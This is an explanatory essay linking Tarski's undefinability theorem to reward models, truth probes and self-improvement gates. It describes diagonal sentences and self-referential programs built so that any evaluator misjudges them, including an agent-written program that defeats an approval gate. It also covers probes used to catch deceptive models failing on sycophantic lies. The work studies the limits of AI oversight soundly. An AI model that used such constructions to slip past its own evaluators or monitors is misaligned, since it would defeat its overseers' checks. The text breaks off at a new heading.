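# Tarski's undefinability theorem and whether a reward model can fully judge its own outputs

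## Tarski's theorem and the reward model

Tarski's undefinability theorem is a result in mathematical logic about the limits of what a formal language can express. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski published it in 1933. In its best-known form, the theorem is that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. A stronger language, such as that of set theory, has a formula that does, but it has no formula that picks out exactly its own true sentences. Kurt Gödel found the same result in 1930 while working toward his incompleteness theorems and described it in a 1931 letter to John von Neumann, but he never published it.

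A reward model is a machine learning program, usually a neural network, that assigns a number to another model's output. Developers use those numbers to train the other model. Sometimes the two are the same network, and a language model grades the answers it writes. This superficially resembles what Tarski ruled out, a language that defines truth for its own sentences. Whether the resemblance goes deeper depends on details of both the theorem and the training.

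### What a definition of truth has to do

Tarski began from a modest requirement. Whatever else "true" means, the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The left side of that equivalence has the name of a sentence (the quotation marks make the name), and the right side has the sentence itself. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, put the general pattern as follows:

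X is true if and only if p,

where p stands for any sentence of the language and X for a name of that sentence. This is the T-schema. Tarski counted a definition of "true" as adequate only if every instance of the schema follows from it. A single instance fixes what truth comes to for one sentence, and the definition has to deliver all of them at once.

Truth is easy to define for a small language. Tarski, in *Truth and Proof* (1969), imagined a fragment of English with exactly 1,000 sentences, numbered s1 to s1,000, none of which contains the word "true". A sentence x of the fragment is true if and only if either x is "s1" and s1, or x is "s2" and s2, and so on down the list. Every instance of the T-schema for the fragment follows from this definition. But the definition contains all thousand sentences as parts, so it must be an English sentence outside the fragment.

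An adequate definition of truth also doesn't settle which sentences are true. Tarski's example was "the three bisectors of every triangle meet in one point". The definition makes that sentence true if the bisectors always meet and false if they do not, but only geometry can establish which. A truth predicate in Tarski's sense therefore doesn't provide a way to detect truth, which matters a good deal when a program gives the verdicts.

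Tarski called the language under discussion the object language, and the language that contains the definition of truth for it the metalanguage. The terms are relative, because defining truth for the metalanguage requires treating it as an object language and moving up to a further metalanguage, and so on through a hierarchy.

The liar paradox is the reason for keeping the two apart. Tarski's version was a sentence of the form "The sentence printed on page p, line n, is not true", printed at that same page and line. The T-schema, combined with the observation that this is the sentence printed there, implies that the sentence is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski traced the contradiction to two assumptions. The first is that the language is "semantically closed", meaning that it contains names for its own sentences, has the word "true" for them, and allows every instance of the T-schema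 to be asserted. The second is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. He kept the laws of logic and gave up the closed language. Checking the printed page is inessential to the paradox, because arithmetic can supply the same self-reference.

### Sentences as numbers

The symbols of the language of arithmetic are 0, s for "the successor of", +, ×, =, variables, and logical signs for "not", "if", "every" and the like. Its sentences are about numbers, and it has no quotation marks for naming strings of symbols. Gödel gave every string its own number. In the scheme used in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, "0" has code 1 and "=" has code 5, so the string "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. The string's code is the product of the first three primes raised to those powers, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Because prime factorisation is unique, the string can be recovered from the number.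 The language also has a numeral for 2430, written as 0 preceded by 2430 successor signs, which can serve as a name for "0 = 0". Logicians write ⌜φ⌝ for the numeral of the code of φ, and the corners can be read as quotation marks.

Properties of strings now become properties of numbers. In this scheme, a number codes a variable exactly when it equals 2 to the power 12 + 2y for some y, and arithmetic has a formula for that. Arithmetic has a formula for every property that a mechanical procedure can check, so it also has formulas for "codes a sentence" and "n codes a proof of the sentence with code m". For the same reason, it has a formula for substitution, the operation of replacing a variable with a numeral.

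Getting a sentence to concern itself still takes some ingenuity. In the usual codings a sentence cannot contain the numeral of its own code. The way round is easiest to see in English, and the textbook gives it there first. Take a predicate and write it after its own quotation: "is English" is English. Call the result the diagonalization of the predicate. Now diagonalize the predicate "has a diagonalization that is not provable":

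"has a diagonalization that is not provable" has a diagonalization that is not provable.

The subject of this sentence is a predicate, and the diagonalization of that predicate is the sentence itself. So the sentence is true exactly when it is not provable. In *Gödel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar* (1999), Serény discusses a similar sentence about falsehood by the philosopher W. V. Quine and objects that it depends on English word order. In Hungarian, Quine's sentence is ungrammatical without a definite article. Substituting a name for a variable has the same effect in any language, and the formal proof uses substitution.

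The formal version is the diagonal lemma: for every formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that arithmetic proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the following proof.

1. Let S(x, y, z) be the formula for substitution. It holds when x is the code of a formula with one free variable, y is a number, and z is the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral of y into that formula.
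2. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y[A(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)]. It holds of the code of a formula exactly when that formula, applied to its own code, gives a sentence with property A.
3. B(x) is itself a formula, so it has a code. Call the code k, and let D be the sentence B(k).
4. Unpack D. It is true if and only if some y has property A and is the code of what results from putting k into formula number k. But formula number k is B(x), and putting k into it gives B(k), which is D. So the only such y is the code of D, and D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

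D contains the numeral of a different formula and a recipe whose result is D, but no word like "this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) notes that such a sentence is not strictly self-referential but behaves mathematically as if it were. Logicians have never much liked the proof. The philosopher Vann McGee complained that it has "a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone". Salehi (2020) quotes this and several similar remarks in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*.

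### The proof

The theorem follows from the lemma in a few lines. Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) satisfying the T-schema, so that True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ held for every sentence φ of arithmetic.

1. The language has negation, so ¬True(x) is a formula of arithmetic as well.
2. Apply the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x). There is a sentence λ such that λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝).
3. The T-schema covers every sentence, λ included, so λ ↔ True(⌜λ⌝).
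4. Put the two together: True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝). That is a contradiction, so arithmetic has no such formula.

The sentence λ is an arithmetical version of the liar sentence, equivalent to the denial of its own truth. The theorem has two forms, depending on what "holds" means in these steps. If it means "is true of the natural numbers", the conclusion is that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths. If it means "is provable in a given theory", the conclusion is that any theory that extends arithmetic and contains the T-schema is inconsistent.

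Salehi proves that the diagonal lemma and Tarski's theorem imply each other, at least for the version about truth in the natural numbers. If truth is undefinable, any formula Γ(x) offered as a truth predicate must fail for at least one sentence θ, which means that the equivalence Γ(⌜θ⌝) ↔ θ is false. In two-valued logic, the sides of a false equivalence have opposite values, so θ ↔ ¬Γ(⌜θ⌝) is true, and θ is a diagonal sentence for ¬Γ.

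In this weak sense, any mistake produces a diagonal sentence. If a formula misclassifies "2 + 2 = 4", for example, then "2 + 2 = 4" holds exactly when that formula rejects it. The theorem adds that every formula misclassifies at least one sentence. The step-by-step construction shows how to write down such a sentence for any given formula without first checking any of its verdicts.

Salehi gives two proofs that do not use the diagonal lemma, which cast doubt on whether removing λ and similar sentences from the language would solve the problem. One starts from Berry's puzzle about the least number that has no short description. If arithmetic had a truth formula, it would also have a formula for "some formula shorter than z defines the number y". Only finitely many formulas are shorter than any given length, so some numbers have no definition below that length, and one of those numbers is the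 least. Let ℓ be the length of the formula for "x is the least number that no formula shorter than v defines". When v is set to 6ℓ, the full formula has 24 + 5ℓ symbols, which is fewer than 6ℓ. It therefore defines a number that no formula shorter than 6ℓ can define, which is a contradiction.

The other proof uses the growth rates of functions. If arithmetic had a truth formula, one could define in arithmetic a function that eventually exceeds every function definable there, including itself, which is impossible. Salehi acknowledges that it is debatable whether the Berry proof is free of circularity. Still, undefinability evidently does not depend on one peculiar sentence.

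### What the proof uses

The argument needs four things.

1. The language has a name for each of its own sentences.
2. The language has the means to build diagonal sentences, which in practice means a formula for substitution.
3. Negation is classical: the negation of any formula is again a formula, and every sentence is either true or false and never both.
4. The truth predicate is exact and total. It applies to every true sentence and to no other, and no sentence goes without a verdict.

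Any language that contains the arithmetic of addition and multiplication on the natural numbers meets the first two conditions. Some worthwhile languages do not. Tarski gave elementary geometry and the elementary algebra of the real numbers as examples of theories whose provable sentences may be exactly their true ones. For the real numbers, he found an algorithm that decides which sentences are true. These languages are too weak to describe their own syntax.

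A result by the logician Azriel Levy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, shows the role of negation. Set theorists sort the sentences of set theory into grades, Σ₁, Σ₂ and so on, by the pattern of their quantifiers. Levy showed that each grade contains a formula true of exactly the true sentences of that grade. This does not lead to a contradiction, because the negation of a formula in a grade may fall outside it, as ¬True(x) in step 1 of the proof does. Every sentence of set theory is equivalent to one in some grade, but no single grade contains equivalents of them all.

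Removing the word "not" is not enough by itself to prevent paradox, though. Curry's sentence says, "If this sentence is true, then F", where F is any claim, and an ordinary conditional and the T-schema are enough to derive F from it. Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional holds and its first half is true, so F follows. This proves the conditional, which is the sentence itself. The sentence is therefore true, and F follows without the supposition.

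The T-schema requires a formula to be right about every sentence, so one that erred only on λ would fail it despite being a very good guide to truth. Any actual formula makes infinitely many errors, because if it made only finitely many, a logician could list them and patch the formula to obtain the definition that the theorem excludes. The theorem does not establish what share of all sentences these errors make up, and nothing in the proof suggests that they fall on sentences anyone cares about.

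### A richer language

Truth for arithmetic is not definable in arithmetic, so defining it takes a different language, the metalanguage. Tarski required the metalanguage to contain the object language, or at least a translation of it, because the right-hand side of every T-schema instance is an object-language sentence. The metalanguage needs the usual logical vocabulary and a name for each object-language sentence, to use on the left-hand side. It must also be "essentially richer" than the object language. Tarski admitted that this notion is hard to define in general, but for the languages he mostly had in mind, it meant having variables of a higher logical type. For example, the metalanguage might have variables over sets of things where the object language has only variables over things.

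Tarski held that truth for an object language can be defined if and only if the metalanguage is "essentially richer". Otherwise, one can usually translate the metalanguage, including the truth definition, back into the object language, and the liar paradox returns. Critics have since argued that Tarski's claim is false unless "essentially richer" means only "able to contain the truth definition".

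Using set theory as a metalanguage for arithmetic shows what the extra strength is for. Tarski defined truth using satisfaction, a relation between formulas and assignments of objects to variables. He couldn't define truth directly by starting with the simplest sentences and working upward, because "for all x, G" contains the formula G, which has a free variable and so is neither true nor false. An assignment satisfies "F and G" if it satisfies both F and G. It satisfies "for all x, G" if every assignment that differs from it at most in the value of x satisfies G. A sentence is true if every assignment satisfies it.

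These clauses explain satisfaction for one formula in terms of satisfaction for others, so they are not yet a definition. A set theorist can turn them into one by defining "assignment a satisfies F" to mean that there is a relation S that obeys all the clauses and holds between a and F. Such an S is an infinite set of pairs, so this definition can be written in set theory but not in arithmetic, whose variables range over single numbers. Set theory can then prove every instance of the T-schema for arithmetic. It cannot define truth for its own sentences, and mathematicians who want such a definition usually give it informally, in English.

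Undefinability is often confused with incompleteness and undecidability. A set of sentences is definable if some formula picks it out, and computable if some algorithm decides which sentences belong to it. A sentence is provable if it follows from stated axioms. Tarski's theorem is that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetic sentences. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Undecidability here means that no algorithm decides which sentences of arithmetic are true. Tarski's theorem implies versions of both other results. Arithmetic does have a formula that defines the provable sentences, so they cannot be the same set as the true ones. If the axioms are true, everything provable from them is true, so some truths must be unprovable.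 The set of truths is also not computable, because every computable set is definable. However, a definable set need not be computable. For example, the set of theorems that follow from the usual axioms of arithmetic is definable, but no algorithm decides it.

### What a reward model is

A language model produces text piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Training on a large body of writing makes the text fluent, but it can still be unhelpful or false. To get better answers, developers need a signal that ranks outputs. For most tasks, nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer, so developers fit one to examples.

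The usual starting point is a pile of comparisons. Let the prompt be "Is 91 a prime number?", with two responses, "Yes, 91 is prime" and "No, 91 is 7 × 13". A human rater marks the second as better. From many thousands of such choices the developers fit a network r that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). A common fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

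P(raters prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has a chance of about 88 per cent. Fitting adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the differences between scores, adding 10 to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the probabilities. A raw reward therefore has no built-in line between good and bad, and anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to choose a threshold, such as 0.5 on a score rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

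The scores then train the generator, the model that writes the answers. It produces several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and an algorithm shifts the generator's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats over a great many prompts. A typical objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

the average score minus a penalty for drift. Here π is the generator in its current state, π₀ is the model it started as, KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. The penalty is there because r is only an estimate. On outputs unlike any that the raters compared, a high score may simply be an error, and a process that searches for high scores will tend to find such errors. Nothing in the loop refers to the raters' standard itself.

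That standard usually covers more than truth. Raters also reward clarity, tact and compliance with a set of rules, and developers may care about all of these. We can call the whole property that developers want the scores to track "acceptability". For some tasks, they don't need a learned evaluator, because a test suite can score code and a proof checker can score a formal proof. These verdicts are an external anchor because they don't depend on the generator's weights or on anything the generator has approved.

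A language model can be both the generator and the evaluator. One common way to build a reward model is to take a trained language model, replace the final layer, which gives probabilities for the next piece of text, with a layer that gives one number, and fit the result to comparisons. A simpler way is to give an ordinary language model the question, the answer and a statement of the standard, and ask it for a grade. The same network can then write an answer under one prompt and grade it under another. It is a shared judge if training on those grades changes the evaluator along with the generator, and a frozen judge if a fixed copy does the grading while the generator changes. Experiments that train models on their own grades have tried both.

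### Three ways of being inside

Describing such an evaluator as "inside the system it judges" conflates three largely unrelated situations.

For Tarski's theorem, an evaluator is inside the system if it shares a language with the outputs, meaning that the sentences it judges include sentences about its own verdicts. English has such sentences, for example "the evaluator scores this sentence below 0.5", and a prompt can contain them. A reward model from another company, with other weights and other data, is therefore inside the system as soon as the generator can write about its scores. However, Tarski thought the problem of defining truth has a precise meaning only for languages with an exactly specified structure, and English is not one of them. He would only guess that an exactly specified language as close as possible to everyday speech would be inconsistent.

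An evaluator may share the generator's weights, but weights play no part in Tarski's proof. For example, a single network could both propose chess moves and rate them. No chess move is a claim about a rating, so nothing like λ can arise. Shared weights do raise a practical concern, because a gap in the network's knowledge that leads it to write a wrong answer may also lead it to grade that answer highly. Every training step that changes the answers also changes the grading.

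An evaluator that shares no weights with the generator may still have learned from the same human comparisons. If the raters tended to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the generator will lean towards confident answers and the evaluator will score them highly, so checking one against the other will not reveal the problem. The two are more closely linked when the evaluator's training labels come from the generator's own outputs, or from earlier verdicts on those outputs, without any external check.

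Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. Freezing the judge stops its weights from changing with the generator's, but both models still work in English and share the same early training. Fresh labels from new raters reduce the overlap in their training signal, but the models still share a language. Restricting the output language so that it has no terms for the evaluator's verdicts rules out the liar sentence, but does not remove a blind spot that both models share.

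*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Tarski's theorem directly to generative models. It concludes that no system whose internal reasoning is in the language of arithmetic can define a complete truth predicate for its own arithmetical sentences. This is correct as logic, but whether it applies to a neural network depends on the condition about internal reasoning. Logicians stipulate the language of a formal theory, but nobody has stipulated which part of a neural network, whether its weights or the outputs that people read as English, would count as a formula that defines truth.

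A more concrete version of the question avoids that difficulty. Let V(s) be the score that an evaluator gives to a sentence s, with 0.5 as the threshold. Can V(s) be at least 0.5 exactly when s is true, for every sentence s of a language that also contains sentences about V? For arithmetic the answer is no, and undecidability alone shows this if V is a fixed program that accepts sentences of any length. Tarski's argument also gives a particular sentence to try, and a reason to think that more computing power would not help V judge it. But the argument holds only where the four assumptions hold, and a trained network has a bounded input, graded scores and a known tendency to make mistakes. It is also unclear how much of the argument still applies when "acceptable" replaces "true", or whether an evaluator that shares the generator's weights or training signal has limits of a different kind,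 for which Tarski's theorem is at most an analogy.

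## The case that an evaluator cannot judge everything it can express

Tarski's argument carries over to reward models most directly if we set aside formal theories and treat an evaluator simply as something that takes a sentence and returns a score. If the language of those sentences can also refer to that score, someone can write a sentence that the evaluator must misjudge.

### A sentence about a score

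Let V0 be a program that returns a number from 0 to 1 for every sentence, and let it accept a sentence as true if the number is at least 0.5. The diagonal sentence for V0, which we can call D0, is:

V0 scores this sentence below 0.5.

If V0 gives D0 a score below 0.5, such as 0.3, then D0 is true and V0 has rejected a true sentence. If the score is 0.5 or higher, such as 0.7, then D0 is false and V0 has accepted a false sentence.

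This resembles the liar paradox without being contradictory. The liar sentence produces a contradiction because the T-schema requires "true" to apply to exactly the true sentences, but we don't have to assume that any of V0's scores are correct. V0 is a program that returned 0.3, and that output makes D0 true and V0's score wrong.

A second evaluator can correct the mistake. Let V1 be a program that can run V0. Given D0, it runs V0 on D0, reads the result 0.3, and returns 0.98, which is right. But V1 has a diagonal sentence of its own, D1: "V1 scores this sentence below 0.5." The method that worked on D0 fails here. To find its own score for D1, V1 would have to run itself on D1, and that run would have to start another, without end. A program that always returns a score must break off at some point and guess, and any guess is wrong. A third evaluator, V2, can run V1 and get D1 right, but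 V2 then gets D2 wrong. With some invented scores:

| Sentence | V0 | V1 | V2 | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | true |
| D1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.02 | false |
| D2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | true |

Only the entries on the diagonal have to be errors. V0 happens to be right about D1 and D2, even though it cannot run V1 or V2. Combining the three evaluators doesn't help, because a program W that averages their scores or takes a vote is also an evaluator, and it must misjudge the sentence "W scores this sentence below 0.5".

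If V1 works by running V0, it needs more computing time than V0 has. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) treats this as a general feature of bounded machines, because simulation always has some overhead and so no machine can simulate itself within its own time limit. If V0 stops after a million steps, V1 needs more than a million to run it and read off the score. V1 does not need better judgement, though, and could be very bad at history or chemistry and still be right about D0.

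Banning sentences that mention themselves would not save V0. Consider two sentences, neither of which mentions itself:

A: V0 scores sentence B at 0.5 or higher.
B: V0 scores sentence A below 0.5.

If V0 were right about both A and B, it would accept A exactly when it accepts B, and accept B exactly when it rejects A. These conditions contradict each other, so V0 is wrong about at least one of the two.

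Another reply is that D0 is meaningless and so has no correct score. *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) considers a sentence stating that a given assignment of truth values makes the sentence itself false, and concludes that it is undeniably meaningful if the language can refer to the assignment. This is even clearer when the assignment is a program, because anyone can run V0 and check the score it gives D0.

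V0 could also abstain, but then the sentence "V0 does not accept this sentence" causes trouble. If V0 abstains on it, the sentence is true, and V0 has failed to accept a truth. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) gives a general version, in which an evaluator that never errs must leave its own diagonal item undecided. Abstaining is still an improvement, since a missing verdict usually does less harm than a wrong one, but it means V0 no longer judges everything.

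An evaluator that judges a subject perfectly can lose that ability once outputs can refer to its verdicts, even in a domain without the messiness of English. Sifnaios (2026), in *The gate of self-address*, starts from domains in which a perfect judge exists, such as sentences about adding whole numbers, without multiplication, whose truth an algorithm can decide. Sifnaios then adds a single symbol, ASK, whose value is the judge's verdict on the item that contains it. The enlarged domain has an item that succeeds exactly when the judge marks it as a failure, so no judge can give a correct verdict on it. The rest of the domain is as easy to judge as before.

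Sifnaios also considers a judge that revises its verdicts. Every item starts with the verdict 0, and each new round uses the previous round's verdicts as the answers to ASK. Each round is computable, but the verdict on the diagonal item, D0, alternates between 0 and 1 forever, so showing an evaluator its last verdict and asking it to reconsider will not settle D0. When n items use ASK on one another, the verdicts can take as many as 2ⁿ − 1 rounds to repeat.

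### A test on a truth probe

In July 2026, Abel Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* applied this argument to a kind of evaluator that AI safety researchers already use. A language model turns each text it reads into a vector, a long list of numbers. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the vectors of true sentences from those of false ones. Often a single direction in the space of vectors separates the two groups surprisingly well. If such a direction tracked truth in general, researchers could use a probe to detect when a model is being deceptive.

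Jansma, a complex-systems scientist, asks what a probe should return for a sentence stating that the probe's score for that sentence is FALSE. Neither answer is correct, because the sentence is true if the probe returns FALSE and false if it returns TRUE. He concludes that no definable probe can exactly capture truth for a language that can describe the probe and its outputs, as English can.

He then tried it on Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. He took the difference between the average vectors of true and false sentences, measured how far each sentence lay along that direction, and fitted a logistic regression to turn the distance into a score. After training on 120 labelled sentences, this probe was 94 per cent accurate on 36 held-out sentences. Its only mistakes were on arithmetical sentences such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its scores on diagonal sentences were erratic, but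 it correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone does not explain the erratic scores.

The test adds very little to the argument, and Jansma calls it a toy example. The probe got 34 of 36 right, so its real accuracy on sentences of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 98 per cent. A bigger problem is that the argument implies an error whatever the score, not erratic scores. A probe that returned a steady 0.9 for every diagonal sentence would be just as wrong.

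The scores may also be erratic because the diagonal sentences describe a probe that the model has no information about, so its vectors are unlikely to contain the answer. A better control would be a sentence about the probe but not about itself, such as "The truth probe scores 'Paris is in France' below 0.5". If the scores for such sentences are also erratic, the diagonal construction is not the cause.

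Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths and on several kinds of lying. The probes generalized well between most of these domains but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. None of these failures depends on a sentence about the probe, and for anyone trying to catch a deceptive model, they are probably a more urgent problem than such sentences.

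### The pattern behind the examples

Jansma presents his attack as an instance of a theorem that the mathematician William Lawvere published in 1969. Lawvere stated it in category theory, a general language for describing structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky restates it with ordinary sets and functions in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*.

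Picture a square table whose rows and columns carry the same labels, the members of a set T. Each cell contains a value from a set Y, and f(t, u) is the value in row t and column u. Now take a function α that changes every value in Y, so that α(y) is never equal to y. Apply it to the diagonal of the table to get a new list:

g(t) = α(f(t, t)).

The theorem states that g is not a column of the table. If g were the column labelled c, the entry in row c would satisfy f(c, c) = g(c) = α(f(c, c)), so α would leave that value unchanged, which is impossible because α changes every value. For example, with three labels and a diagonal of 1, 0, 0, swapping 0 and 1 gives 0, 1, 1, which differs from the first column in the first row, the second column in the second row, and the third column in the third row.

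To apply this to an evaluator V, let the labels be English predicates. The cell in row a and column b holds V's verdict, 1 or 0, on the sentence that puts predicate b after the quotation of a. Row "is short" and column "contains a verb" gives the verdict on "'is short' contains a verb". Let α swap 1 and 0. Then g(a) is 1 exactly when V rejects the sentence that applies a to itself. English has a predicate for that:

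"yields a sentence that V rejects when put after its own quotation".

If V judged every sentence with this predicate correctly, the predicate's column would be g, which the theorem rules out. So V misjudges at least one sentence in the column. The proof shows that an error occurs in the row for the same predicate, where the sentence is a version of D0 without the word "this".

Yanofsky derives Cantor's theorem on infinite sets, Russell's paradox, Turing's halting problem and Tarski's theorem from the same short proof. He concludes that "there are really no paradoxes. There are limitations", and that a contradiction appears only when someone assumes that a limitation does not exist. He also proves a version that changes cells off the diagonal. The new list is still missing from the table as long as every column has at least one changed cell.

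Adding more possible verdicts does not necessarily help. Yanofsky considers three values, true, false and meaningless, and a function that sends true to false and the other two to true. That function has no fixed point either, so a three-valued judge cannot consistently evaluate the sentence "This sentence is false or meaningless." A scale from 0 to 1 is more promising, because negation, which sends v to 1 − v, leaves 0.5 unchanged, though Jansma notes that the problem returns with sentences about a sharp threshold.

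The theorem about tables needs no assumptions about language. It is harder to establish that the language has a predicate for g, since a language that cannot refer to V's verdicts has no such predicate. This step requires Tarski's first two conditions, that the language has names for its sentences and the means to build diagonal ones.

### Outputs that run the evaluator

Few people will type D0 into a chat window, but generators also write code, and code can run an evaluator. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that proposes changes to itself and a gate, possibly a reward model, that approves or rejects each one. The current agent is a program p and the proposed replacement is a program q. In the paper's simplest case, a program's true score is 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

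Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate approves and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Then q is an improvement on p exactly when the gate rejects it, so no program that always halts can approve all the improvements and nothing else. The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program can score higher than another.

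Moser and colleagues say plainly that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no algorithm decides any non-trivial property of what programs do. Their paper is more useful on the obvious defences:

- A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time does no better, because a deterministic program could work through every sequence of coin flips and take the likelier verdict.
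- Hiding the gate's code prevents the agent from constructing q, but q exists all the same, so the guarantee is still false.
- A gate that only has to pick one good update from a list, and can read the code that generates the list, fails on a list built around its own choice.

The main theorems were checked in Lean, a proof-checking language. The impossibility results concern programs that may run for an unlimited time. Another theorem restores the guarantees when the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps and the gate has a limited number of proposals to check.

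### Is a model's reasoning a formal theory?

Another argument is based on what a model can prove. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) describes a sequence of ever larger systems. Each has a generative model, a procedure for producing answers, and a "reasoning theory" Tₙ, which for questions of logic is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. A system's utility is the probability that it solves a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

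Majumdar's main theorem is that the gain in utility from one system to the next must shrink to zero. He assumes that no system loses the ability to do a task that an earlier one could do, so utility never falls. Because utility is a probability, it also can't exceed 1, and the gains must therefore approach zero. This holds for any such sequence, but it is a weak limit. If successive systems solve 50, 75, 87.5 per cent of the tasks and so on, the gains shrink to zero while the share of solved tasks approaches 100 per cent. The assumption is also doubtful for neural networks, because retraining can make a model worse at tasks it used to do well.

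In the logical part, Majumdar assumes that each Tₙ is consistent, has axioms that a computer could list, and includes enough arithmetic for a 1936 theorem by J. Barkley Rosser to apply. By that theorem, which strengthens Gödel's, there is a sentence that Tₙ neither proves nor refutes. Majumdar counts this as a task that the system cannot solve. A larger system may be able to prove that sentence, but by Rosser's theorem there is another that the larger system cannot settle, so every system in the sequence leaves some task unsolved. As further obstacles, he cites Tarski's theorem and Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, but his proof that unsolved tasks persist uses only Rosser's theorem.

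That proof has a gap. Majumdar shows that the system does not settle the Rosser sentence by proof, and infers that the system does not solve it at all. This does not follow, because a system might give the right answer without a proof, as a reward model does whenever it is right. The argument would work if only proofs counted as solutions, but then it would not apply to evaluators that return scores.

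The assumption of consistency is also hard to defend. A language model typically gives every string of text some probability, so if Tₙ contains whatever the model might output, it contains every sentence and its negation. If Tₙ contains only what the model usually affirms, its contents depend on how someone words the question, and the model can affirm a claim in one conversation and deny it in the next. In classical logic, a single contradiction proves every sentence, so by Majumdar's definition an inconsistent system would solve every logical task, which is clearly not what he intends.

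Another objection, from *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), is that treating a language model as a formal system and diagonalizing inside it would require the model to reason explicitly about its own rules, which are scattered through its weights and inaccessible to its reasoning. This seems right against Majumdar's approach, but it doesn't protect V0 from error. The person who writes D0 needs a name for V0, but V0 can be wrong without any insight into its own weights.

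Majumdar's assumptions do fit a system that submits every answer to a proof checker with fixed, consistent axioms, because every answer the checker accepts is a theorem. Moser and colleagues study an agent that changes itself only when it has a proof that the change is an improvement. If the proof system is sound, the agent never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

### Every computable evaluator misses some truth of arithmetic

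A stronger argument does not depend on how the evaluator produces its scores. Let V be any program that takes a sentence of arithmetic and always returns a score. V may be a neural network, a proof checker, a committee of models or a table of answers.

1. Sentences have code numbers, so the sentences that V accepts correspond to a set of numbers. V is a program that always halts, so this set is computable.
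2. Arithmetic has a formula for every computable set. A run of a program that halts is a finite series of steps, and a single number can code the whole series. The formula Acc(x) is true if some number codes a run of V on sentence number x that ends with a score of at least 0.5.
3. Apply the diagonal lemma to ¬Acc(x). This gives a sentence D of arithmetic such that D ↔ ¬Acc(⌜D⌝).
4. If V accepts D, then D is false. If V rejects D, then D is true. Either way V has misjudged it.

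The argument doesn't depend on who trained V, whether it shares weights with a generator, or whether it has ever been given an output about itself. D contains only numbers, variables and logical signs, so filtering out sentences that mention evaluators would not remove it. But D is long, because arithmetic has no short name for V like "V0", and D must instead contain the whole program, including the weights. For a network with 4 billion weights of 16 bits each, that means about 8 gigabytes of data, far more than such a network can process at once. The limit on input length is therefore an obvious possible way around the argument.

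*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) has a similar theorem with a much weaker basis. It lists all computable language models and all inputs, then constructs a "ground truth" that disagrees with the first model on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. But this ground truth is constructed only to disagree with the models, and nothing ties it to a question anybody would ask. The argument from arithmetic instead compares V's judgments with the truths about whole numbers, which do not depend on V.

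The same paper adds that a second language model cannot eliminate the first one's errors, because the theorem applies to the second model too. This is correct if "eliminate" means removing every error. But although every evaluator misjudges some sentence, there is no sentence that every evaluator misjudges. A program that accepts everything is right about every true sentence, and one that rejects everything is right about every false one. A second evaluator may therefore catch any particular error of the first, and perhaps most of the errors that matter.

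Undecidability alone would show that V must fail, but Tarski's theorem also covers evaluators that no computer could run to completion. Suppose a program revises its evaluator forever, producing V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, and a sentence is finally accepted if every version from some point on accepts it. There may be no way to compute which sentences are finally accepted, since nobody can tell when a verdict has been revised for the last time. But "every version from some point on accepts sentence x" is a formula of arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma applies to its negation and gives a sentence that the final verdicts get wrong.

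A finite number of human labels does not change this, because a programmer could write them all into the program. Moser and colleagues exclude from their theorems any evaluator that keeps consulting people, on the grounds that a gate that asks a human is not a computable procedure. The argument from arithmetic would apply to such an evaluator only if some formula described the people's answers.

When the evaluators are programs, moving the judge outside the system has a limited benefit. V1 can be right about all of V0's verdicts, including the one on D0, but it is no closer than V0 to being right about all of arithmetic.

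## The case that one language can hold its own truth predicate

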